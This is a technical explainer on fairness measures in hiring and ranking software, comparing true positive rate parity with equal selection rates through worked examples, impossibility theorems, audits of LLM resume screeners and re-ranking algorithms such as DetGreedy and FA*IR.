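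*A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* shows that, under the usual assumptions about test scores and performance, a suitable definition of acceptable performance can make any gap in selection consistent with Thorndike's rule. The paper proposes tying the definition to the number of openings. If the employer can accept 10% of all applicants, acceptable performance is the level that 10% of them could reach. Cole's rule also needs a pass point, so an employer that reports TPR parity should state its pass point, justify it, and show what happens if it moves.

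### Small numbers

TPR is harder to estimate than a selection rate because it uses only the qualified people. Group B's TPR is 60% (12 of 20 qualified people selected), with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The margin for the gap between the two groups is about 26 points. Changing a single rating in group B could move its TPR by several points.

A gap between TPRs of 60% and 50% is statistically significant only with about 190 qualified people in each group. If one applicant in five is qualified, that takes about 950 people with known outcomes per group. A gap between selection rates of 30% and 20% is significant with only about 145 applicants per group, and measuring it requires no outcome data. Few employers hire 950 people from a minority group into one job. They can combine data from several jobs, but "qualified" may then mean something different for each.

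Research on these methods often ignores errors from estimating probabilities with limited data. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) note that this is common and do the same in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the rates are known. An employer that adjusts its ranking to close a gap in a small sample may be correcting for chance, and may create a real gap among the next applicants.

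### Tests on hiring software

Recent research on large language models (LLMs) avoids the problem of missing outcomes by using invented candidates. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated a resume that met the requirements of each of 186 job descriptions. They then made a second version by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, so they knew which resume in each pair was better. They tested nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025, which could choose a resume or decline to choose.

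Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better resume in 96% of pairs, but Llama 3.3 70B did so in only about half when the resumes differed by one qualification. Most models' errors were refusals to choose. When the better and worse candidates came from different groups, the models made errors at similar rates across races and sexes. This result is close to true positive rate parity, although it comes from comparing pairs rather than a whole shortlist.

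The results differed when the two candidates were equally qualified. When resumes mentioned race or sex explicitly, for example through an award, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of pairs and other candidates in 24% on average. When the models had to choose one candidate, they selected white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. A model can therefore treat groups alike when one candidate is clearly better and still favour a group when candidates are tied. Ties and near-ties may be common in a crowded applicant pool.

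Two other audits also use no outcome labels. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares callback rates for paired Black and white profiles across 6,006 job postings. *PopResume* (2026) separates the part of a gap due to job-relevant qualifications from the part due to features that stand in for race or sex. All three audits replace the supervisor's opinion with resume content, which removes one source of bias, but none of them can show whether the candidate would have done the job well.

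## Why the two criteria give different shortlists

The claims-handler shortlist met true positive rate parity but had a disparate impact ratio of only 0.67. The results differ because the groups have different base rates, 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The gap between the two measures can be calculated for any shortlist with simple arithmetic.

### The link between the two measures

In group A, 24 of the 100 applicants were both qualified and shortlisted. There are two ways to reach that 24%. The company shortlisted 60% of the 40% who were qualified. Equally, 80% of the 30% whom it shortlisted were qualified. The two products must be equal for any group and any shortlist:

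Selection rate × precision = TPR × base rate

Dividing by precision gives:

Selection rate = TPR × base rate ÷ precision

The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, so it splits into three factors:

Disparate impact ratio = (TPR of B ÷ TPR of A) × (base rate of B ÷ base rate of A) × (precision of A ÷ precision of B)

For the claims job, the disparate impact ratio is 1 × 0.5 × (0.80 ÷ 0.60), or 0.67. TPR parity fixes the first factor at 1 but does not constrain the other two.

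The two criteria coincide when the other two factors, base rate and precision, cancel out. The simplest case is when both groups have the same base rate and the same precision, so the ratio of their selection rates equals the ratio of their TPRs. Equal base rates alone are not enough. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 40 of them qualified, and the company shortlists 24 of those 40. It also shortlists 6 unqualified people from group A and 16 from group B. The TPR is 60% in both groups, but the selection rates are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 0.75.

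### One ranking, three shortlists

Suppose a larger employer has 500 applicants from each group and 150 interview places. Group A has 200 qualified applicants and group B has 100. The employer can interview the 150 applicants with the highest scores, or it can choose how many places each group gets and fill them from the top of that group's ranking.

| | Unadjusted | TPR parity | Ratio of at least 0.8 |
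|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, A and B | 120 and 30 | 95 and 55 | 83 and 67 |
| Qualified among them, A and B | 90 and 24 | 74 and 37 | 65 and 42 |
| Selection rate, A and B | 24% and 6% | 19% and 11% | 16.6% and 13.4% |
| TPR, A and B | 45% and 24% | 37% and 37% | 32.5% and 42% |
| Precision, A and B | 75% and 80% | 78% and 67% | 78% and 63% |
| TPR ratio (B ÷ A) | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Base-rate ratio (B ÷ A) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
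| Precision ratio (A ÷ B) | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Qualified people selected | 114 | 111 | 107 |

The unadjusted list fails both criteria. To reach TPR parity, the employer replaces 25 people from group A with 25 from group B. The disparate impact ratio is then 0.58, well below four-fifths, and the gap in selection rates is 3.5 standard deviations from zero, so a plaintiff could cite both as evidence of adverse impact.

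Replacing 12 more people raises the disparate impact ratio above 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, and makes the gap in selection rates statistically insignificant. But it also opens a TPR gap in the other direction, because a qualified person in group B now has a 42% chance of an interview, compared with 32.5% in group A.

The later replacements also cause a larger net loss of qualified people. Of the first 25 people removed from the shortlist, 16 are qualified, compared with 13 of their replacements, a net loss of 3. Of the next 12 removed, 9 are qualified, compared with 5 of their replacements, a net loss of 4. The loss grows because the employer is removing stronger and stronger candidates from group A and adding weaker and weaker ones from group B. These numbers are invented, and the loss in a real system depends on how well it predicts who is qualified.

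Better software would not remove the conflict. If the employer had 300 places and software that never made a mistake, it would select exactly the 200 qualified people from group A and the 100 from group B. The TPR would be 100% in both groups and the disparate impact ratio would be 0.5. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, suggests checking whether a perfect predictor would satisfy a fairness measure. Equal selection rates fail this check, which he calls useful but weak.

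A shortlist can satisfy both criteria exactly despite unequal base rates, but only if precision differs between the groups by the same ratio as the base rates. Suppose the employer selected 75 people from each group, of whom 60 from A and 30 from B were qualified. Both groups would have a selection rate of 15% and a TPR of 30%. But the 67 highest-ranked people in group B include 42 who are qualified, so to select only 30 the employer would have to pass over qualified candidates from B in favour of lower-ranked ones from the same group.

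Equalized odds is stricter than true positive rate parity because it also requires equal false positive rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a selection rule can satisfy both equalized odds and equal selection rates only if the base rates are equal or the rule is random. They imagine a bank that screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom will repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom will. In both groups, it approves 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who won't. All the rates are equal because approval is unrelated to whether an applicant will repay, as it would be if the bank chose at random.

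Some methods try to achieve both kinds of parity by removing information about group membership from the data, but they have the same problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ between groups, removing this information both overall and within each outcome class also removes everything that predicts the outcome.

### Equal precision and calibrated scores

An employer may also want a score to mean the same thing for every group. If a score is calibrated, 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 turn out to be qualified. Similarly, a shortlist has equal precision if the same share of the people selected from each group is qualified.

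The conflict between these demands and equal error rates became well known through a dispute over criminal justice. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Northpointe, its developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the disparity ProPublica found follows from the equality that Northpointe defended. In the terms used here, her equation is:

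False positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. In the COMPAS data, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

A shortlist can have both TPR parity and equal precision if the false positive rates differ, as Miconi and *Fairness Metrics* (2020) both point out. In the 1,000-applicant example, the employer would select 100 people from group A, 74 of them qualified, and 50 from group B, 37 of them qualified. Precision is 74% and TPR 37% in both groups. This list also meets Thorndike's 1971 rule, because each group's selection rate is half its base rate. The disparate impact ratio then equals the base-rate ratio, 0.5, so requiring equal precision as well as TPR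 parity moves the employer further from the four-fifths threshold.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and so do unqualified people. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of its members who are qualified, so the average score must be 0.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. If x is the average score of unqualified people and y that of qualified people, then:

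Group A: 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

Group B: 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

When the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means the software is always right. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have other solutions too.

Relaxing the conditions helps less than one might hope. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) keeps calibration and requires only that qualified people have the same average score in both groups. The best method is then to pick some people at random from the group the software predicts better and replace their scores with that group's average. In the example, an excellent applicant from group A could have a score of 0.9 replaced with 0.4 by chance. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object.

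A gap in TPR therefore does not prove that the scores are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simulation in which the scores are calibrated by construction and the base rates are 50% and 30%. At every shared cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has both a higher TPR and a higher false positive rate. Giving the other group a separate, lower cut-off of 0.30 makes the two groups' false positive rates equal, at 26.9%.

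Separate cut-offs leave the scores calibrated. Adding points to group B's scores produces the same shortlist, but the scores are no longer calibrated, because a score of 0.45 then means different things in the two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that uncalibrated scores give a decision-maker a reason to treat people with the same score differently. Unequal precision could have a similar effect. On the TPR-parity shortlist, 78% of the people from group A and 67% of those from group B are qualified, and a recruiter who noticed this over several rounds of interviews might begin to discount candidates from B.

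These theorems matter more when the base-rate gap is larger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible measures, and concludes that the theorems often overstate the practical conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a model can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the base rates are nearly equal. The two findings are consistent if the gaps in many real datasets are modest. With base rates of 40% and 36%, TPR parity and equal precision give a disparate impact ratio of 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule. With 40% and 20%, the ratio is 0.5, which is too low for a small tolerance to fix. Bargh and colleagues sensibly recommend checking the base rates before adopting equal selection rates as a standard.

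### What a gap in base rates means

The conflict in the example comes entirely from two numbers in the employer's records, 200 and 100. Such records can show large gaps between groups. Barach reports that in a set of American census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have the favourable label, an income above $50,000. Few people would conclude that men are nearly three times as likely as women to be capable workers.

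A recorded gap can have several causes, and all of them can be present at once. The label may be faulty and show a gap between groups that are equally able. The groups may differ in current ability because some had better schools or first jobs. Or they may differ for reasons that nobody considers unjust, such as a preference for other work.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argued that people who disagree about fairness measures often disagree about these explanations without saying so. They separate the quality an employer cares about, such as knowledge of the job, from what it can observe, such as years of experience. Under the worldview they call "what you see is what you get", the observations accurately reflect that quality. Under the one they call "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in that quality, so any recorded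 gap is a distortion.

Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", on which the groups do differ today but the employer should treat them as if they did not, because the causes were outside people's control. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that the two readings raise different moral questions even though the mathematics is the same. For example, members of one group may have less money and take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships in sales. Even if everyone had the same potential at birth, the first group is now worse at selling, and a perfectly accurate test would show it. Hertweck and colleagues call this "life's bias" and distinguish it from "measurement bias", where the test itself is wrong.

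Each worldview supports a different criterion. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) say in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* that a model amplifies disparity if its selection rates differ by more than the groups' true base rates do. They prove that if the groups are truly equal, a model must select them at equal rates to avoid amplification. If the records are accurate, equalized odds, which includes TPR parity, prevents amplification and still allows a perfectly accurate model.

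The dispute is therefore partly factual. If supervisors had overlooked half of group B's qualified people, and each group actually had 200, the base-rate factor would be 1. A shortlist with equal TPRs and equal precision, measured on the correct labels, would then also have equal selection rates.

### The case for each side

People who think recorded gaps reflect real differences can point to jobs where the relevant ability plainly differs between groups. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of physical strength, where a predictive model might be useless if it had to select men and women at equal rates. They also calculate that if the true base rates are 40% and 20%, no model with equal selection rates can classify more than 90% of people correctly, averaged over the two groups. Friedler and colleagues argue that if the groups really differ, forcing equal outcomes discriminates against members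 of the better-performing group, who lose places to less skilled people.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue against requiring equal error rates as well as equal selection rates. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ between groups even when the predictions rest on good information. Using data on defendants, they equalised false positive rates by making the risk scores for Black defendants less accurate, until the scores were barely better than random. A judge relying on those scores would choose which Black defendants to detain largely by chance. An employer could likewise close a TPR gap by making its predictions worse for the group it now predicts well.

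However, there is a large body of evidence that employers' records contain discrimination. Fabris and colleagues describe field experiments in which researchers sent employers matched applications, and Black applicants heard back less often than otherwise identical white ones. Most such experiments also found discrimination against women in jobs dominated by men, and against men in jobs dominated by women. Rejections shape later records, because people who are turned away don't gain experience, which recruiters treat as a main sign of suitability. Recruiters also favour graduates of prestigious institutions and people who seem to fit the company's culture, which tends to reproduce the existing workforce.

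Faulty labels undermine TPR parity and equalized odds but not equal selection rates. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates were hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to employment.

When a gap between groups comes from unequal earlier opportunity, the argument for equal selection rates rests on responsibility. Hertweck and colleagues write that it seems unfair for people to be disadvantaged by something they did nothing to bring about, whether that is a biased test or a poor start in life. But they doubt that the cause of a gap alone can settle whether rates should be equal. In their example, discrimination has concentrated pollution in one group's neighbourhoods, and the pollution causes a severe disease in unborn children. A perfect test finds every case, and the treatment has side effects. The gap in diagnoses is unjust, but equalising treatment rates would harm at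 least one person and help nobody.

The example doesn't transfer perfectly to hiring, because nearly every applicant wants the job, but it shows that one also has to ask who gains and who loses from an adjustment. Reuben Binns, in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), likewise argues that the real disagreement is about why base rates differ, for example because of personal choices or unjust structures, and not about the measures themselves.

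An employer that buys a re-ranking tool may adopt one of these beliefs without noticing. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) classifies ranking methods partly by the worldview each is based on.

### What evidence a firm could gather

A firm can test whether its labels are faulty by comparing them with a measure that supervisors do not control. For claims handlers, this might be the share of decisions that a later review overturned, or the marks someone gives a sample of files without seeing the names. If a 20-point gap in ratings shrinks to 10 points on the blind marks, about half of the recorded gap is probably an artefact of the ratings.

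Yeom and Tschantz offer a way to use such an estimate. In their "hybrid" worldview, a fraction α of the recorded gap is real, and the gap in selection rates should not exceed α times the recorded gap. If α is one half and the recorded gap is 20 points, the limit is 10 points. In the 1,000-applicant example, the unadjusted shortlist fails with a gap of 18 points, and the TPR-parity shortlist passes with a gap of 8. The test is lenient when places are scarce. If α were 1, the unadjusted shortlist would pass, although it includes 45% of the qualified people in one group and 24% in the other.

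Records still need to be checked after they are rebalanced to give both groups the same base rate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this rebalancing on data from a large experiment on age discrimination in hiring. Models trained on the rebalanced data looked unbiased on the usual measures, but a 10% disparity remained once the researchers corrected the test labels. In some conditions, the direction of the measured discrimination reversed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) draws on the same finding and reports several fairness measures together, since a single measure can hide the trade-off.

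A firm that looks only at final selection rates might also wrongly conclude that it has no gap to explain. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, using about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022. Men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but there were substantial disparities within the process. The agency also lacked key information about how its supplier's software matched candidates to jobs.

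To find out whether a real gap comes from missed opportunities, the firm could follow its new hires. If people without an internship start behind and catch up within six months, the gap reflects experience that the firm can supply, and it can compare the cost of training them with the cost of rejecting them. If they never catch up, the firm can tell from the performance data that the difference matters for the job, but not whether it ought to help make up for an injustice that it did not cause. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, for whom the answer depends on the age at which society should stop equalizing opportunities and start holding people responsible for their own choices.

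## Algorithms that adjust a ranking to either criterion

An employer that has chosen a criterion still has to produce a list of names that meets it. Suppose ten people apply for a job and the employer has time to interview five. Its software scored the six applicants from group A at 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80 and 0.74, and the four from group B at 0.86, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.62. A.95 denotes the group A applicant who scored 0.95.

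The five highest scorers are A.95, A.91, A.88, B.86 and A.84. The employer would interview four of the six people in group A (67%) and one of the four in group B (25%), which gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.38.

### Group cut-offs for equal selection rates

The simplest remedy is a separate cut-off for each group. If five of the ten applicants get interviews, equal selection rates mean interviewing half of each group, three people from A and two from B. With cut-offs of 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B, B.79 gains an interview and A.84 loses one. Title VII's ban on altering test results expressly covers different cut-off scores by race or sex, so this method has the clearest legal problem in the United States.

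The employer needs each applicant's group and score, but no information about who is qualified. If it sets the cut-offs in advance from last year's applicants, it can give each applicant a decision on the day they apply, but the selection rates will match only if the two years' applicants are alike. In a small pool, replacing one person can change the ratio a lot. Replacing A.84 with B.79 raises it from 0.38 to 1, and no shortlist of five gives a ratio in between for an employer aiming for 0.8.

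Reject-option classification changes only decisions near a shared cut-off. The employer sets a margin around the cut-off, and everyone from the disadvantaged group within that margin passes while everyone else within it fails. With a cut-off of 0.82 and a margin of 0.04, the results change only for A.84 and B.79, so the shortlist is the same as with group cut-offs.

*Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that helps only the people whom the software seems to have marked down for their group. It scores a sample of group B members twice, once as members of B and once as if they belonged to A. A second model is trained on the largest differences to recognise similar cases, and the people it identifies get the decision they would have received as members of A. The method needs no labels, and nobody in group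 A gets a different decision. In six comparisons on income, credit and reoffending data, it kept accuracy close to the original model's, but reject-option classification improved the disparate impact ratio more in five. The method also suits a pass mark better than a fixed number of places. If B.79 would have scored 0.85 as a member of A, six people would pass the cut-off of 0.82, and the employer would still have to drop one.

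### DetGreedy

DetGreedy is one of four re-ranking algorithms that Geyik and colleagues designed for LinkedIn Recruiter, and LinkedIn adopted it for all Recruiter users after a live test. It fills the list one place at a time. The employer sets a target share for each group, here 40% for B and 60% for A, which are their shares of the applicants. At each place, the algorithm multiplies the target share by the number of places so far. Rounded down, the result is the group's minimum; rounded up, it is the maximum. Two rules then decide who comes next:

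1. If any group is below its minimum, take the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that are.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

| Place | Minimum and maximum for A | Minimum and maximum for B | Candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | A.95 | Highest score |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 | A.91 | Highest score |
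| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | B.86 | B is below its minimum |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | A.88 | Highest score |
| 5 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | B.79 | B is below its minimum |

The top five are the same candidates as in the list from the group cut-offs, in a different order, and A.84 is now sixth. With two or three groups and enough candidates in each, the algorithm keeps every group at or above its minimum at every list length, so a recruiter who reads only the first three names still sees one person from group B.

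DetGreedy places each candidate based on who is already on the list, instead of giving each one a new score. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that this matters because ranking by scores alone can miss the best available trade-offs between usefulness and fairness. Employers can try DetGreedy without LinkedIn's software. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, lists a version in the open-source toolkit AIF360.

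The target share set for each group determines which criterion the ranking meets. If the target is the group's share of all applicants, selection rates are equal. LinkedIn instead uses each gender's share of the members who meet the recruiter's search criteria, and treats those members as the qualified ones. Geyik and colleagues therefore describe the result as equal opportunity, or TPR parity.

The description is right only if everybody on the list is qualified, or if precision is the same in both groups. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, group B had a third of the qualified people, but TPR parity required giving it 55 of the 150 places because the software was less precise for group B. A DetGreedy target of one third would have given it only 50. Meeting a recruiter's search criteria is also a much looser standard than being able to do the job.

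### FA\*IR's statistical test

DetGreedy corrects every shortfall of a whole person, even one that could easily be due to chance. FA\*IR (Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) changes a ranking only if the shortfall is statistically significant. The employer names a protected group and a minimum share for it. The test compares the ranking with an imaginary one in which a coin, weighted to match that share, decides at each place whether the next person comes from the protected group.

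With a minimum share of 40%, the chance that the coin puts nobody from group B in the first four places is 0.6⁴, or 13%. For the first five places it is 8%. At a significance level of 10%, a ranking therefore fails if it has no B candidate in the first five places. By the same calculation, it fails if it has fewer than two in the first nine. The original ranking has B.86 fourth, B.79 seventh and B.70 ninth, so it passes and FA\*IR does not change it, although the disparate impact ratio of the top five is 0.38.

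When a ranking fails the test, the algorithm goes down the list and fills each place with the best remaining candidate, or with the best remaining protected candidate where the table of minimum counts requires one. Zehlike and colleagues applied the test to searches on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. The first ten results for copywriters included one woman, in seventh place, and failed the 40% standard at the fifth place. The first ten for economists also included one woman, in first place, and failed at the ninth.

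FA\*IR measures a candidate's loss from an adjustment as the amount by which they outscored the lowest-scoring person ranked above them. On the DetGreedy list, A.84 has a loss of 0.05 because B.79 ranks higher, and A.88 has a loss of 0.02 because B.86 ranks higher. Among rankings that pass the test and keep each group in score order, FA\*IR produces the one that minimizes the largest loss among candidates left off the list.

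Testing every length of the list adds chances to reject a fair ranking by accident. On a list of ten with a 40% minimum, the two requirements together reject about 11% of fair rankings instead of 10%. On a list of 1,000, each test needs a significance level of about 1% to keep the overall rejection rate for fair rankings at 10%. Zehlike and colleagues could find no suitable level for a 40-name list with a minimum of 40% or less. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) also reports that an earlier adjustment did not work for very short rankings with a low minimum.

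Another flaw of the coin is that it gives group B the same chance at every place, however many of its members are already on the list. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez et al., 2025) instead draws names at random from the actual pool without putting them back. The chance of drawing no B candidate in the first four places is 7%, so the test requires one by the fourth place, two by the seventh and three by the ninth, before any correction for repeated tests. The original ranking passes because it has B candidates in exactly those places, but it would fail if B.86 or B.79 stood one place lower.

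The difference is largest when the list includes much of the pool or the protected group is small. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues note that the two calculations diverge once the list exceeds about a tenth of the pool, which is common in hiring. Their method handles only two groups. Neither it nor FA\*IR uses labels. According to *Fairness in Ranking*, FA\*IR assumes that differences between the groups' scores come from different circumstances, which is close to the worldview that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

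These methods all start from one ranking, but an employer may have several, for example from three recruiters or language models. Merging them can push an underrepresented group lower. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives the first optimal algorithm for merging several rankings into one top-k list that gives each group a preset share.

### Group cut-offs for equal true positive rates

To equalise true positive rates, the employer also needs past candidates whose outcomes it knows. Suppose its records contain five qualified people from each group, with these scores:

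- Group A: 0.72, 0.82, 0.83, 0.90, 0.93
- Group B: 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.84, 0.90

Cut-offs of 0.83 for group A and 0.81 for group B pass three of the five qualified people in each group, a TPR of 60%. Among today's ten applicants, they select A.95, A.91, A.88, A.84 and B.86, the same five people as the unadjusted ranking.

Hardt and colleagues' procedure tries different target true positive rates, finds the cut-off that gives each group that rate, and keeps the target with the lowest loss from errors. An employer with a fixed number of places could instead lower both cut-offs, keeping the groups' rates equal, until the list is full. Labels are needed only to set the cut-offs, which can then be applied to a new applicant using just their score and group.

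Five past people per group is far too few to measure the TPR gap reliably. In the example, a shared cut-off of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 or 0.84 would select the same five applicants today, but the TPR gap in the past records is 20 points at 0.81, 40 at 0.82, 20 at 0.83 and zero at 0.84. An employer could therefore report parity or a serious gap for the same shortlist, depending on which of these cut-offs it chose.

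### Randomised cut-offs

With few past candidates, the possible rates also come in steps, so no single cut-off passes exactly half of five people. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs. In group A, everyone who scores at least 0.90 gets an interview, and a coin toss decides for anyone who scores at least 0.83 but below 0.90. On average, this passes two and a half of the five past qualified people, or 50%. For group B, the cut-offs are 0.84 and 0.81. Among today's applicants, A.95, A.91 and B.86 are certain of an interview, while A.88 and A.84 each depend on a coin toss, so the shortlist may have three, four or five names.

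Larger samples make the steps small enough to ignore, but equalized odds usually needs a lottery however large the sample. Suppose the cut-off for group B passes 60% of its qualified people and 20% of its unqualified ones. The software predicts better for group A, where a cut-off that passes 60% of the qualified people would pass only 10% of the unqualified. To match group B on both rates, the employer could use two cut-offs for group A:

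| Cut-off for group A | Qualified people who pass | Unqualified people who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 5% |
| Lenient | 90% | 65% |
| Strict three times in four, lenient once in four | 60% | 20% |

Applicants from group A who score between the two cut-offs then have a one-in-four chance of being selected, so the employer randomly rejects some better candidates in favour of weaker ones.

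### Rescoring against past qualified candidates

A pair of cut-offs equalises TPRs at one length of list. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, give a method that equalises them at every length. It replaces each candidate's score with the share of past qualified people in the same group who scored no higher. Statisticians call this share the cumulative distribution function, or CDF, so the method is CDF rescoring. With the same ten past employees, it gives:

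| Candidate | Past qualified people in the same group who scored no higher | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A.95 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| A.91 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| B.86 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| A.88 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| A.84 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| B.79 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| A.80, A.74 and B.70 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| B.62 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

If the old scores break ties, B.86 rises from fourth place to third, and B.79 from seventh to sixth. The members of the top five don't change.

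The method works because it puts the qualified people of both groups on one scale. The five past employees from group A get new scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and so do the five from group B. Any cut-off on the new scale therefore passes the same share of each group's past employees, though the match is exact only for them.

The label errors that Fabris and colleagues describe affect the new scores directly. If supervisors had failed to recognise the two group B employees who scored 0.66 and 0.74, the new score of B.79 would fall from 0.4 to 0.

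Nandy and colleagues also allow partial correction. They convert the new scores back to the original scale, then take a weighted average of the new and old scores. A weight of 1 on the new scores gives full parity, and a weight of 0 leaves the ranking unchanged. At LinkedIn, they used a weight of 0.99 for recommendations of people to connect with, where the two groups were frequent and infrequent users of the site. Invitations sent to infrequent users rose by 5.7%, and those sent to frequent users did not change significantly. Parity is easier to achieve there than for a job with five interviews, because a member who sends one more invitation takes nothing away from anyone else.

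They also correct for position bias, which arises when the label is a recruiter's response. A good candidate in 40th place often gets no response because nobody read that far, so the records undercount qualified people who ranked low. If candidates in a given position get half the responses they would have got in first place, the correction counts each of their responses twice. It assumes that attention falls off with rank in the same way for every candidate, so it would fail if recruiters skipped one group's names more often than the other's.

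### Equal-opportunity ranking

Rastogi and Joachims designed equal-opportunity ranking to meet their own version of TPR parity at every list length. The algorithm treats each score as the probability that a candidate is qualified, keeps each group in score order, and merges the two groups. At each position, it considers the best remaining candidate from A and from B, and takes the one who leaves the smaller gap between the groups in the share of their expected qualified people selected so far.

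Group A's six scores add up to 5.12 expected qualified people, and group B's four add up to 2.97. Taking A.95 first would give group A 19% of its expected total and group B nothing, a gap of 19 points. Taking B.86 first would leave a gap of 29 points, so A.95 goes first. Adding A.91 next would widen the gap to 36 points, while adding B.86 would narrow it to 10, so the algorithm takes B.86, followed by A.91, B.79 and A.88. After five places, the list includes 54% of group A's expected qualified people and 56% of group B's.

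Rastogi and Joachims prove that, at any length, no other list with as small a gap can have a much higher expected number of qualified people than the algorithm's list. For this list of five, their bound on the difference is less than one hundredth of a person.

Equal-opportunity ranking and CDF rescoring are both designed to achieve TPR parity, but only equal-opportunity ranking gives B.79 an interview. If today's scores are read as probabilities, the unadjusted top five contains 70% of the qualified people in group A and 29% of those in group B. In the past records, cut-offs that select the same five people pass 60% of the past employees in each group. CDF rescoring is meant to produce parity on average over many pools of applicants like those in the past, whereas equal-opportunity ranking is meant to produce it within the current pool. The records cover only five past employees per group,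 so there is little reason to trust them over the probabilities, but the probabilities are reliable only if the model is accurate.

The method requires calibrated scores, but underrating everyone in a group by the same factor does not change the ranking. If the software rated everyone in group B at half their true probability, both the expected number on the list and the group's total would halve, so their ratio would stay the same. The errors would not cancel if the software underrated only the strongest people in group B or put the group in the wrong order.

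In the ten-candidate example, equal-opportunity ranking and DetGreedy choose the same five people because the scores imply similar base rates, 85% and 74%. The two methods differ more when the software has less information about one group. Rastogi and Joachims imagine a medical trial with 17 candidates in group A and 8 in group B, where four people in each group are expected to be eligible. The model has detailed test results for group A and few for group B. In the first four places, a ranking in proportion to group size is expected to find 2.6 eligible people from A and 0.6 from B, while equal-opportunity ranking is expected to find 1.8 and 1.2. The total falls from 3.2 to 3.0, so the reviewers must read a little further to find the same number.

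### Small and overlapping groups

A target share protects a small group only far down the list. If group B makes up 10% of the applicants, DetGreedy does not guarantee it any of the first nine places. FA\*IR, at a significance level of 10%, would accept a ranking with nobody from group B in the first 21.

Adjusting for sex and race separately can also leave out people such as Black women, for the same reason that the separate ratios can miss them. Geyik and colleagues suggest treating each combination as its own group. This creates more groups, and with four or more, DetGreedy can fail to meet its minimums. Suppose the targets are 35% each for white men and white women, and 15% each for Black men and Black women. If the two highest scorers are a Black man and a Black woman, they take the first two places. At the third place, the minimums for white men and white women both rise to one, but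 the algorithm can add only one person.

Geyik and colleagues offer three alternatives. Two give priority to the group that will fall below its minimum soonest. These two never failed in simulations with up to ten groups, but nobody has proved that they always work. The third looks several places ahead and swaps candidates it has already placed, and it provably meets every minimum. All three keep less of the original score order than DetGreedy. FA\*IR has an extension for several protected groups. Rastogi and Joachims leave overlapping groups for later work.

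### Guessed group membership

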